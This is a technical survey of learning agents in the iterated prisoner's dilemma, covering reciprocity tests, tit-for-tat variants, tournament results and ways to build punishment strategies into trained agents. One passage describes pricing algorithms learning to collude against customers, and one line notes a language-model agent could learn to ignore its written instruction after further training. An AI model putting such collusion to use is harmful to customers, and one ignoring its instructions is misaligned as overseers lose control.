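| 0.3 | 6 | 20 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 92 | 100 |

Escaping defection did not lead to lasting cooperation, because fast learning and frequent exploration also disrupted cooperation. Even with the best settings tested, the pairs cooperated in only about 18 per cent of rounds.

An agent without memory can also do poorly with a partner that already reciprocates. Compte tested an agent against a partner that gradually became hostile if the agent defected and could become friendly again only if the agent cooperated. In a version where defecting always earned more in the current round, cooperating throughout would have earned 1.75 points a round. No combination of α and ε earned more than 1.26, because the agent could not tell whether its partner was friendly or hostile.

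*Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) studies memoryless agents that estimate only their immediate payoff. If their chance of exploring does not depend on these estimates, defection is always the outcome that lasts as exploration becomes very rare. One player's exploration can disrupt cooperation, but both must explore at once to leave firmly established defection.

Cooperation can last if the agents explore more often when their estimates are close, as they do under a common rule called softmax. Starting from firmly established defection in normalised payoffs, they value cooperating at −ℓ and defecting at 0. Each time both try cooperating, their estimate for it moves a fraction α of the way towards 1. Before the k-th joint attempt, that estimate is below the one for defecting by

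dₖ = (1 + ℓ)(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1.

For identical agents, cooperation is the lasting outcome if

2(d₁ + d₂ + …) < 1,

counting only the positive terms. The left side measures how hard it is for both players to leave defection, and the right side how hard it is for one player to leave cooperation.

The first term alone contributes 2ℓ, so cooperation requires ℓ < 1/2 however fast the agents learn. The gain g from exploiting a cooperator does not appear in the condition. In the standard example, ℓ is exactly 1/2, so cooperation can never be the only lasting outcome. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, where ℓ = 0.125, memoryless agents would end up cooperating at a learning rate of α = 0.02 but defecting at α = 0.01. For any payoffs, a sufficiently low learning rate leads to defection.

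Compte proposes having the agent defect only when its estimate for defecting exceeds its estimate for cooperating by more than a small margin. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an agent with a margin of 0.04 earned 1.45 points a round against a partner without one, compared with about 1.16 when neither had a margin. The margin therefore helped the agent that used it, but a much larger one would let its partner gain by defecting.

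### Testing for punishment with one forced defection

Agents that punish defection and agents that merely learned to cooperate with each other can behave identically until one defects. An experimenter can tell them apart by turning off learning and exploration, waiting until the agents cooperate steadily, and then forcing one to defect once. The table shows what happens when both agents use the same strategy, and how the defection changes the defector's normalised total.

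| Strategy | After the forced defection | Change in the defector's total |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect once, then cooperate | g − δ |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns exploiting each other | (g − δ(1 + ℓ))/(1 − δ²) |
| Grim trigger | Both defect forever | g − δ/(1 − δ) |
| Always-cooperate, or no memory | Both cooperate again at once | g |

If the change is negative, the partner's response makes defecting unprofitable. If it is positive, a partner could profit by exploiting the agent, even if the two cooperated perfectly during training.

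Leaving learning on could give a misleading result. When one memoryless agent exploits another, the victim's estimated value of cooperating falls, and it may soon start to defect. That can look like punishment even though the victim has not learned a conditional strategy.

A single forced defection also leaves much of an agent's strategy untested. Kasberger and colleagues forced one agent to deviate in three randomly chosen rounds and inferred the other's strategy from its responses. For agents with one round of memory, the inferred strategies closely matched those in the agents' tables. The method can therefore help designers study agents whose strategies they cannot read directly.

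### Price collusion

Economists study the same behaviour in the form of price collusion. Two competing sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, and one defects by undercutting the other. Cooperation between the agents therefore harms their customers.

Pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning algorithm that learned win-stay, lose-shift. If its competitor undercut the collusive price, it charged the competitive price for one period and then returned to the collusive price. Q-learning is usually too slow to train in a live market, but a firm could train such an algorithm beforehand or program the same rule directly.

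Bertrand and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors adopted it. This is consistent with collusion, although we cannot tell from higher margins alone what strategies the algorithms used.

### Choosing the settings

| Setting | Problem if too low | Problem if too high |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Without memory, agents cannot punish defection; with one round, they may be unable to punish it for long enough | Each extra round makes the table four times as large, so training takes longer |
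| Starting estimates | Agents keep defecting, or alternate between cooperation and defection | Cooperating lowers the estimates, and agents may abandon it |
| Learning rate | Learning is slow, and memoryless agents settle on defection | A few exploratory moves can overturn a cooperative strategy |
| Exploration | Agents do not correct mistaken estimates | Random moves disrupt both cooperation and punishment |

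One round of memory is a good starting point if δ > g, and a longer memory is worth considering otherwise. For a table, Bertrand and colleagues' ranges are a reasonable guide to the starting estimates. For a network, a sensible approach is to train first against a random partner, then through self-play with gradually less exploration. A low learning rate suits agents with memory in this setting, although Kasberger and colleagues found that the best rate for separate learners varied between games.

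A final check is to repeat the training with separate tables or networks and different random starting values. If cooperation appears only when the agents share their estimates, it probably depends on them changing strategy at the same moment, and an unfamiliar partner is unlikely to match that timing.

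## Choosing a fallback strategy: tit-for-tat and its alternatives

Independent learners often fail to discover a strategy that rewards cooperation and punishes defection, but a designer can supply one. A fallback strategy is a fixed conditional strategy that an agent uses when it does not know its partner or when cooperation breaks down. It should limit the agent's loss to a defector, which lowers the confidence the agent needs before it cooperates. It should also make cooperation the partner's best response, restore cooperation after a mistake, and be simple enough for a learning partner to recognise.

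No strategy is best on every criterion. The table compares five candidates under the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two-round trigger cooperates until either player departs from the strategy, then defects for two rounds before cooperating again.

| Fallback | Points lost to always-defect at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ at which cooperating is the best response | Cooperation between two copies with 1% errors | r, as measured by a partner that moves at random |
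|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0.50 | 1–2% | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.67 | 50% | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 0.2) | 2.8 | 0.83 | 95% | 0.8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5.3 | None | 97% | 0 |
| Two-round trigger | 3.7 | 0.62 | 95% | 0 |

Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat and grim trigger stop cooperating after one round. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, so it loses a point to the defector every other round.

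The last column shows how easily a simple learner can detect that its moves affect its partner's when it chooses them by coin toss, as in the reciprocity test described earlier. With tit-for-tat, it can detect this immediately. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after both players make the same move. When the learner moves at random, that happens half the time whichever move it made, so its partner seems to be moving at random too. A learner that also remembers its partner's last move can detect the pattern, but one that doesn't will probably learn to defect. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* similarly credits tit-for-tat with being easy to identify and predict, which lets its partners work out that they should cooperate.

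### How patient the partner must be

A tit-for-tat partner copies the player's previous move. If the player plans to cooperate next round, it will earn 3 in that round if it cooperates now and 0 if it defects now, so cooperating now adds 3δ to its discounted payoff. In exchange, the player gives up 2 points now if the partner is about to cooperate, or 1 if the partner is about to defect. Steady cooperation is therefore the best response when 3δ is at least 2, which gives the threshold of 2/3 mentioned earlier. Grim trigger has a lower threshold of 1/2 because it punishes defection for longer.

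Tit-for-tat can be subgame perfect only if cooperating and defecting are worth exactly the same. That is impossible with these payoffs, because the future value of cooperating would have to equal two different costs, 2 points and 1 point. In the donation game the two costs are equal, but tit-for-tat is still subgame perfect only when δ = c/b.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating now is worth 2.7 points in the next round, more than the agent loses this round in either case. The best response to tit-for-tat is therefore to always cooperate, even after a defection. This means that an agent trained only against tit-for-tat has a reason to learn cooperation but no reason to learn retaliation.

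### What mistakes do

Suppose that each intended move goes wrong with probability 1 per cent. A tit-for-tat player then cooperates with probability 0.99 after its partner cooperates and 0.01 after its partner defects. If two such players each cooperate in a share y of rounds in the long run, then

y = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y),

so 0.02y = 0.01 and y = 1/2. One error starts a cycle in which the players take turns exploiting each other. Another error can restore cooperation or turn the cycle into mutual defection. Over time the four outcomes become equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

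Any error rate above zero eventually reduces cooperation to the same 50 per cent, but a lower rate takes longer to do so. At 1 per cent, two tit-for-tat players still cooperate 91 per cent of the time in round 10 and 57 per cent in round 100. Errors at this rate are therefore a modest problem in games of about ten rounds and a serious one in games of several hundred.

Now suppose that both players forgive half of all defections. Each cooperates with probability 0.5 after a defection (errors in the two directions cancel), so

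y = 0.99y + 0.5(1 − y),

which gives y = 0.5/0.51, or about 98 per cent.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players can recover from an accident without randomness, because they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Two grim-trigger players cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before the first accident, which ends their cooperation permanently.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Forgiveness weakens the partner's reason to cooperate. Generous tit-for-tat has a degree of reciprocity of r = 1 − q, and the previous sections showed that cooperating pays in a long donation game only if r is at least c/b. The most an agent can safely forgive is therefore

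q = 1 − c/b.

If b is twice c, the limit is one half. Errors lower it slightly because they multiply r by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. An error rate of 1 per cent lowers the limit to 0.49, so a designer should stay somewhat below the limit the formula gives.

Under the standard payoffs, the limit is 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and approaches 1/3 for a very patient partner. The table shows what an agent loses by staying within this limit.

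| Share of defections forgiven | Long-run cooperation, 1% errors | Long-run cooperation, 5% errors | Lowest δ at which cooperating is the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 74% | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 82% | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 88% | Only as δ approaches 1 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 91% | None |

Forgiving 10 per cent of defections brings most of the benefit. Forgiving half adds little more and, under these payoffs, gives the partner a reason to defect.

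Forgiveness should also be unpredictable. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores isolated accidents. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, and it averages 4 points a round while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) notes that an entry called TESTER, which could defect in this way, beat tit-for-two-tats in a well-known tournament. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so a partner cannot time its defections to escape punishment.

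### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran that tournament and another around 1980, and the two made tit-for-tat famous. He invited people to submit programs and had each one play all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and then won the second, which had 63 entries. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it is not designed to outscore its partner, and it is simple.

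The original code for most of Axelrod's second tournament survives, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran it 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs, so its win in the original tournament was likely but not certain. Otto Borufsen's entry won another 31 per cent. It resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile.

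Tit-for-tat's success also depended on which strategies it faced. Contestants in the second tournament knew how well it had done in the first, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Players cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies to the field, tit-for-tat still won in 61 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on how many they added. In a field of 272 strategies, mostly from a modern library, computer-trained programs took most of the top places. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th.

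In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained programs to maximise their scores against a library of strategies. In their tournament of 176 strategies, trained programs took the first 11 places and tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions. The top program looked up each move in a table, based on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. Like the other leading programs, it retaliated quickly and never defected first, but it exploited weak partners where tit-for-tat would have gone back to cooperating.

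This is good evidence that tit-for-tat is not the best strategy against a known and varied set of opponents. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar partners, because the trained programs had practised against many of the strategies they later faced. When Harper and colleagues trained a deterministic strategy with one round of memory, the result was grim trigger, which would be a poor fallback wherever players sometimes defect by accident.

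Errors change the rankings further. Au and Nau report that tit-for-tat still won a rerun of Axelrod's first tournament with 1 per cent errors, but came sixth of 21 in a rerun of the second with 10 per cent. It fell below tenth place when Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with only 1 per cent errors. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) compared 195 strategies across many kinds of tournament and found that no type of strategy won everywhere. With errors, even the top-ranked strategies did well in some tournaments and badly in others.

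Modelling the partner has worked when errors are frequent. Au and Nau designed a program called DBS that learns rules such as "this partner cooperates after I cooperate". If the partner breaks a rule it has followed consistently, DBS keeps the rule for a few rounds and changes it only if the new behaviour persists. In a 2005 competition with 10 per cent errors, one version came third of 165 entries, while tit-for-tat came 33rd. The two programs ahead of it were helped by other entries designed to give them points. DBS also came first in Harper and colleagues' tournament with 5 per cent errors, although its default settings did not win at 1 per cent. DBS relies on partners behaving consistently, and a partner that is still learning may not.

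### Which strategies hold up against any rivals

Tournament results depend on the entrants, so a designer might prefer a guarantee that covers any set of rivals. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) looked for one in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*. In their evolutionary model, players are very patient and make rare mistakes, and strategies spread if they earn more than average. The paper calls a strategy robust if it can repel every invasion below some fixed size, whatever finite set of strategies the invaders use.

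Always-defect is not robust, because grim-trigger players can take over a population of defectors once their share of the population exceeds a threshold, p*. This threshold falls towards zero as players become more patient.

Grim trigger fails for the same reason. After an accidental defection, two grim-trigger players behave like two defectors. Suppose a variant differs only in that it then cooperates once more, and keeps cooperating if its partner does the same. It loses one round's payoff against ordinary grim trigger, but two players using the variant recover cooperation for the rest of the game. The more patient the players are, the smaller the group of variants that can take over. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that this applies to any strategy that defects forever after some history.

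A strategy is robust only if it is its own best response after every history. Tit-for-tat does not meet this requirement, so unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then exploit the cooperators. Win-stay, lose-shift is robust if 2R > T + P, but the standard payoffs just miss this condition because both sides equal 6. A trigger strategy with a long enough fixed punishment is robust in any prisoner's dilemma.

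The theorem favours strategies that punish for a fixed time and then return to cooperation together. But it describes what happens once a strategy is common, and win-stay, lose-shift and the trigger strategies do well partly because copies of them coordinate their punishments. An agent meeting a stranger cannot count on this coordination. Dal Bó and Pujals note that experiments have found little evidence that people use win-stay, lose-shift.

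### A fallback that infers its partner's strategy

A fallback could also adapt. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied a player that uses Bayes' rule to estimate how often its partner cooperates after each move, then cooperates at the same rates. They tested it in a donation game where b was ten times c when a shared resource was plentiful and twice c when it was depleted. Any defection depleted the resource.

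At δ = 0.9, this Bayesian tit-for-tat resisted most partners that rarely returned cooperation while the resource was plentiful. It also raised cooperation in evolving populations, but Patra and colleagues had excluded from those populations every strategy that played tit-for-tat or always cooperated in the plentiful state. Bayesian tit-for-tat could not keep out unconditional cooperators or some strategies close to tit-for-tat, partly because two Bayesian players sometimes defect on each other. It starts with a coin toss and needs several rounds to learn, which is a large part of a game that lasts ten rounds on average. These results give little reason to prefer it to ordinary tit-for-tat as a first response to a stranger.

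### Partners who can leave

Every strategy so far punishes a defector in later rounds, so none of them deters a partner that can leave after defecting and start again with a clean record. Such a partner could earn 5 points in every round by exploiting a series of agents that open with cooperation.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analysed this problem in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, using a model in which two players follow planned sequences of moves and start again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. Cooperation is stable in this model only if it follows a "hazing period" in which both players defect. A player that betrays its partner has to go through this period again.

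Even very patient players need two rounds of hazing under the standard payoffs. A player that repeatedly defects in the third round and then leaves earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33, while one that stays and cooperates earns 3 a round after the hazing. One round of hazing would not deter defection, because a defector would alternate between 1 and 5, which also averages 3. Two rounds are enough if δ is above 0.62, the same threshold as for the two-round trigger, because the hazing serves as the punishment. At δ = 0.9, each player in an honest pair loses 3.8 of the 30 discounted points it could have earned without hazing.

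Accidental breakups make hazing less effective because honest players have to repeat it too. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of hazing are enough only if the chance of an accidental restart is below about 31 per cent a round. Russell and colleagues found that simulated populations settled on longer hazing periods more often than on the shortest one that works, so evolution did not reliably produce the most profitable arrangement.

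Hazing also requires both players to expect it, because a stranger that opens with cooperation would see it as an unprovoked defection. Where partners can leave, a designer therefore needs either a shared convention about how to begin or a record of each player's past behaviour that carries over to its next game.

### Two objections to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat never beats its partner, because it never defects first and so can at best draw. Some critics object to this, but it matters only if the agent's goal is to outscore its partner, in which case the payoffs should reflect that. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, tit-for-tat won no matches and always-defect won about 162 of 175, but none of the 15 strategies that won the most matches was among the 15 highest scorers. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, always-defect wins by 14 points to 9, but a player that always cooperated would have earned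 30.

A more serious worry is that a partner that knows the agent's fallback can exploit it if the partner is impatient, or if the agent forgives too much or on a predictable schedule. Against tit-for-tat, a partner with δ above 2/3 cannot do better than cooperate, even if it knows the fallback.

A fixed fallback can even protect an agent from manipulation. Garrido-Merchán describes extortionate strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. These strategies depend only on the previous round but can force a fixed, unequal division of the gains from cooperation. An agent that adapts to raise its own payoff will end up accepting that division. An agent playing tit-for-tat will not, and both players end up defecting. The agent then earns only 1 point a round, but a partner that can learn has a reason to stop extorting.

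### Matching the fallback to the situation

The thresholds below are for the standard payoffs; for other games, the formulas above give the equivalents.

| Partner | Errors | Patience | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar or still learning | Almost none, or about 1% in games of around ten rounds | δ above 0.67 | Tit-for-tat |
| Unfamiliar or still learning | 1–5% in longer games | δ above 0.67/(1 − q) | Generous tit-for-tat, with q around 0.2 at δ = 0.9 |
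| A copy of the agent | About 1% | δ above 0.62 | Two-round trigger; win-stay, lose-shift in games where δ > g |
| Knows the agent's strategy | Almost none | δ between 0.5 and 0.62 | Grim trigger |
| Has consistent habits | 5–10% | Long games | A strategy that models the partner, such as DBS |
| Can leave and start again | Accidental restarts below 31% a round at δ = 0.9 | δ above 0.62 | Two opening rounds of defection, if both players expect them |
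| Any | Any | δ below 0.5 | Always-defect, since no punishment is strong enough |

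## Building a fallback into a trained agent

An agent can play tit-for-tat only if every move is either cooperation or defection. In Coins, the board game described earlier, a player can only step up, down, left or right, and a step left could be the start of a theft or just another route to the player's own coin. An agent in such a game must work out what cooperation would look like, notice when its partner departs from it, and punish each departure by the right amount.

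In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed two ways to build a fallback into a trained agent: approximate Markov tit-for-tat and consequentialist conditional cooperation. Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché proposed a third, learning tit-for-tat, in 2020.

| Method | What counts as a departure | What the agent must observe during play | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | A move that gains the partner more than the cooperative move would | The state of the game and the partner's moves | Both players' reward rules, and a simulator or accurate value estimates |
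| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | A fall in the agent's own average reward | Its own rewards | An estimate of what cooperation earns |
| Learning tit-for-tat | Moves that do not fit a partner learning to cooperate | The state, and the partner's moves and rewards | A model of how a cooperative partner learns |

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In a Markov game, the state, such as the positions on a board, contains everything relevant to what happens next. Lerer and Peysakhovich build and run the agent as follows.

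1. Train two policies (rules for choosing a move in each state) through self-play. For the cooperative policy, reward both copies with the sum of their scores. For the selfish policy, reward each copy with its own score, which leads to defection.
2. Start the game with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, check what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place.
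3. If the two moves differ, simulate the game many times from each of them, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average score is its gain from the departure.
4. Add these gains to a running balance, and keep cooperating while the balance is below a threshold.
5. Once the balance crosses the threshold, play the selfish policy for k steps, where k is just large enough to cost the partner more than α times the balance (α is above 1). Then reset the balance and return to cooperation.

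Step 3 is based on the consequences of the partner's actions, so a partner that takes a different route to the same coin accumulates no debt. The agent returns to cooperation after k steps whatever the partner does, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates again only after the partner does. A partner that always defects can therefore exploit the agent again after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time so that each punishment is longer than the last.

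### How long to punish

With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, a partner that defects once on a cooperating agent gains 2 points. During the punishment, both players defect, so the partner earns 1 point a round instead of 3.

| Rounds of punishment | Partner's loss, valued when the punishment starts | Partner's loss, valued when it defects | Net result of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | +0.20 |
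| 2 | 3.80 | 3.42 | −1.42 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.88 | −2.88 |

One round of punishment is not quite enough. With α = 1.5, the loss must exceed 3 points, so the agent punishes for two rounds, and with α = 2 it punishes for three. Since the punishment starts a round late, α should be at least 1/δ, or about 1.11 here.

Tit-for-tat needs to defect for only one round here because the partner must cooperate during that round to restore cooperation, and so earns 0 instead of 1.

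In Coins, the thief gains 1 point from a theft and the victim loses 2. If both colours are equally common and two selfish players are equally likely to reach each coin, each averages 0 points per coin, compared with 0.5 when both cooperate. It therefore takes about two coins of mutual selfish play to cancel the thief's gain. New coins take ten steps on average to appear, so the punishment lasts more than 20 steps.

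### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich played 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. The table gives average scores in Coins.

| Agent's strategy | With a copy | Against a selfish partner | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
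| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

The tit-for-tat agent's partner earned about twice as much by cooperating as by being selfish. Grim trigger switched permanently to the selfish policy after the partner's first unexpected move. It did no better than pure selfishness, because even cooperative partners sometimes chose a different route.

The evidence from Pong is weaker. Copies of the agent did nearly as well as pure cooperators, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a partner gains by cooperating with the agent. In its summary, a cooperative partner scores 2.5 points more than a selfish one, but in its full results they score the same.

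In Coins, a selfish learner trained against a fixed copy of the tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate, and both earned more as a result. Learners trained against a fixed cooperator or a fixed selfish player learned to take every coin. Like any agent trained only against tit-for-tat, the learner that cooperated may still have been easy to exploit.

### False alarms

The running balance accumulates errors as well as real gains. If the partner's simulated scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the agent runs 100 simulations from each move, each estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Over 20 harmless departures, the balance would cross a threshold of 3 points in more than a quarter of games. With 400 simulations from each move, it would cross in about 4 per cent of games.

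In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) report running into this problem when they rebuilt the method. Long simulations made the estimates so noisy that agents punished innocent partners. The researchers switched to comparing immediate rewards, which removes the noise but would miss a departure whose benefit comes later.

More simulations do not help if the estimates are biased. An error of 0.01 points per step in the partner's favour accumulates and reaches a threshold of 3 after 300 steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich found bias a particular problem when a neural network estimated the gains directly. Cooperative players never take each other's coins, so the network had no examples of theft to learn from until the researchers added training games that mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves.

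A false alarm appears in the record of play as a punishment that follows many small debits and no visible loss to the agent. Running more simulations helps if the debits are scattered around zero. If they lean to one side, the estimates need retraining on a wider range of states. Raising the threshold also helps, but it lets a partner keep any total gain below the threshold.

### Retaliation that never ends

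A false alarm can do lasting damage when both players use this method. In the next example, each player punishes any defection with two rounds of defection and ignores its partner's moves while punishing. Player A wrongly detects a defection in round 1.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| Player B | C | C | D | D | C | D | D |

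B sees A's first punishing move as a defection and begins its own punishment a round later. When A returns to cooperation in round 4, B is still punishing, so A starts punishing again. The cycle repeats every three rounds, and both players average 2 points instead of 3.

This cycle is recognisable because both players punish at a fixed interval, one round longer than the punishment itself. A threshold above 4 points would stop it, because A gains only 4 by defecting for two rounds on a partner that keeps cooperating. But it would also let a partner defect twice without being punished. A better remedy is for players to recognise each other's punishments. The two-round trigger from the previous section does this by having any defection start the punishment for both players at the same time.

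### Judging the partner by one's own rewards

An agent that cannot see what its partner does can use consequentialist conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as its own average reward stays above a threshold and otherwise playing the selfish policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in Pong and in a fishing game where each player sees only its own side of a lake. Young fish become more valuable as they swim across, so cooperating means leaving them for the other player. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that the method sustained cooperation, but also showed that an agent can misjudge its partner's intentions if it looks only at consequences.

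The threshold is hard to set. Under the standard payoffs, a threshold of 2 lets a partner defect in every third round. The agent averages exactly 2 and keeps cooperating, while the partner averages 3.67, more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. A threshold close to 3 allows less of this exploitation but causes more false alarms. If each reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100 rounds has a standard error of 0.2, so a threshold of 2.6 would wrongly flag a cooperative partner about 2 per cent of the time after 100 rounds.

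A long average also responds slowly. After 100 rounds of cooperation, a partner could defect 15 times in a row before the average fell below 2.6. This delay appears in the record as a run of low rewards with no change in the agent's behaviour. Averaging over only recent rounds would shorten the delay.

This rule can also lead to endless retaliation. If both players' averages fall below the threshold, both defect and earn 1 point a round, which keeps their averages low. The designer can prevent this by scheduling occasional returns to cooperation.

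### Punishing departures in how the partner learns

A partner that is still learning may play badly because it has not yet learned to cooperate. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat to distinguish such a partner from one that is learning to be selfish.

The agent fits two models to its partner's recent moves. One describes a learner that tries to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and explores at an unknown rate. The other is a flexible network that just predicts the moves. After each 20-step episode, the agent resamples the recent data many times and compares how well the two models fit each sample. If the flexible model fits better in at least a share q of the samples, the agent minimises its partner's reward for an episode.

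With q = 0.95, two copies of the agent learned to cooperate in both Coins and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent also punished an ordinary selfish learner, though this lowered the agent's own score. A harder opponent was an "exploiter" that simulated the agent's test, assuming that q was 0.95, and defected only when it expected to escape detection. The next table gives average payoffs over the first 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2.

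| Agent's q | Two copies | Agent against the exploiter | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28 and −1.20 | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13 and −1.10 | −1.21 | −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.11 and −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

With a low q, the agent catches the exploiter, but its copies punish each other more often. Even at q = 0.95, the exploiter gained little more than a cooperative copy did, and every pair eventually settled on mutual cooperation.

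Some false alarms occurred when a player could reach a coin by several equally short paths. Because of tiny differences in estimated value, the model assigned far too high a probability to a cooperative partner taking one particular path. Clifton and Riché solved this by treating moves with nearly equal values as equal.

The agents also announce their punishments. An agent that receives an announcement does not retaliate and stops updating its model of the partner until the punishment ends. This prevents the cycle in the earlier example, but only if the partner understands the signal and uses it honestly.

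### Keeping the fallback through further training

Further training can remove a fallback without visibly changing how the agent plays. The gradient formulas for the donation game imply that an agent with strongly reciprocal partners becomes more forgiving, though slowly if those partners rarely defect. Once it forgives too much, a new partner can exploit it, so a designer should repeat the forced-defection test after each round of training.

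One protection is to keep the switching rule in ordinary code, outside the trained network, and freeze the policies it switches between. If the policies must keep learning, each needs its own reward, as in learning tit-for-tat, and some training partners should defect.

For language-model agents, the fallback can be a written instruction. Piche and colleagues wrote one for Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game described earlier. They defined cooperation as telling the truth about one's hand and giving all ten coins to the player who valued them more, and defection as lying and claiming all ten. They instructed the model to cooperate first and then copy its partner's last choice. Such an instruction does not depend on what the model learned in self-play, but a model later trained to maximize its own score could learn to ignore the instruction.

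### When agents disagree about what is fair

All these methods need a definition of cooperation. Maximising the total score is a natural choice when the players are in the same position, but when they aren't, reasonable designers may disagree. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose B or S and earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose B, they earn 4 and 1, and if both choose S, they earn 2 each. B gives the higher total, but S is better for the worse-off player.

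Two agents trained on these different standards would choose differently every time and earn nothing. Neither would punish the other, because neither gains from the mismatch.

In more complex games, agents can mistake the disagreement for defection. Stastny and colleagues built a version of Coins in which maximising the players' total reward favours one player. A standard that also values equality lets the other player take an extra coin now and then. An agent that maximises the total treats this as defection and retaliates. The researchers scored each pair from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best possible result under either standard.

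| Standard player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts total score | Player 2 accepts equality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement severely lowered the pair's score in only one of the two possible arrangements, presumably the one in which each player kept to the standard that favoured it. The pair scored 0.92 in the other.

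You can identify this problem from the record of play if each agent does well with its own copies but the two repeatedly punish each other for moves that would be acceptable under another standard. Longer punishments or more accurate estimates will not help. Stastny and colleagues instead gave agents a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another standard on the list. If it does, the agent draws a new standard at random and continues to cooperate.

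This raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player was flexible. But a flexible agent always ends up accepting the standard of a partner that refuses to change. Designers who can communicate should therefore agree on a standard before deploying their agents. If they cannot communicate, the list should contain only outcomes that each designer would accept permanently.

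### Switching among several strategies

An older approach gives the agent several ready-made strategies, or "experts", and lets it switch between them. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham set three goals for such an agent. It should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of partners, reach a good equilibrium with a copy of itself, and never average much less than it could guarantee itself whatever its partner does.

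The Manipulator algorithm first explores and offers its partner a deal, punishing the partner for breaking it. It then continues with the deal, plays a best response to the partner's apparent strategy, or falls back on a default. If its average payoff drops below the guaranteed minimum, which is 1 point a round in the standard example, it plays the safe strategy until the average recovers. The minimum is guaranteed only in the long run. An agent that loses its first ten rounds to a defector doesn't bring its average up to 0.95 until round 200.

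Manipulator earned more with copies of itself than any other algorithm in a test of many games, each lasting 200,000 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a simpler strategy that offered the deal without exploring did better, partly because its partners could understand it more easily. Exploration also becomes impractical if partners have long memories, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with memory length.

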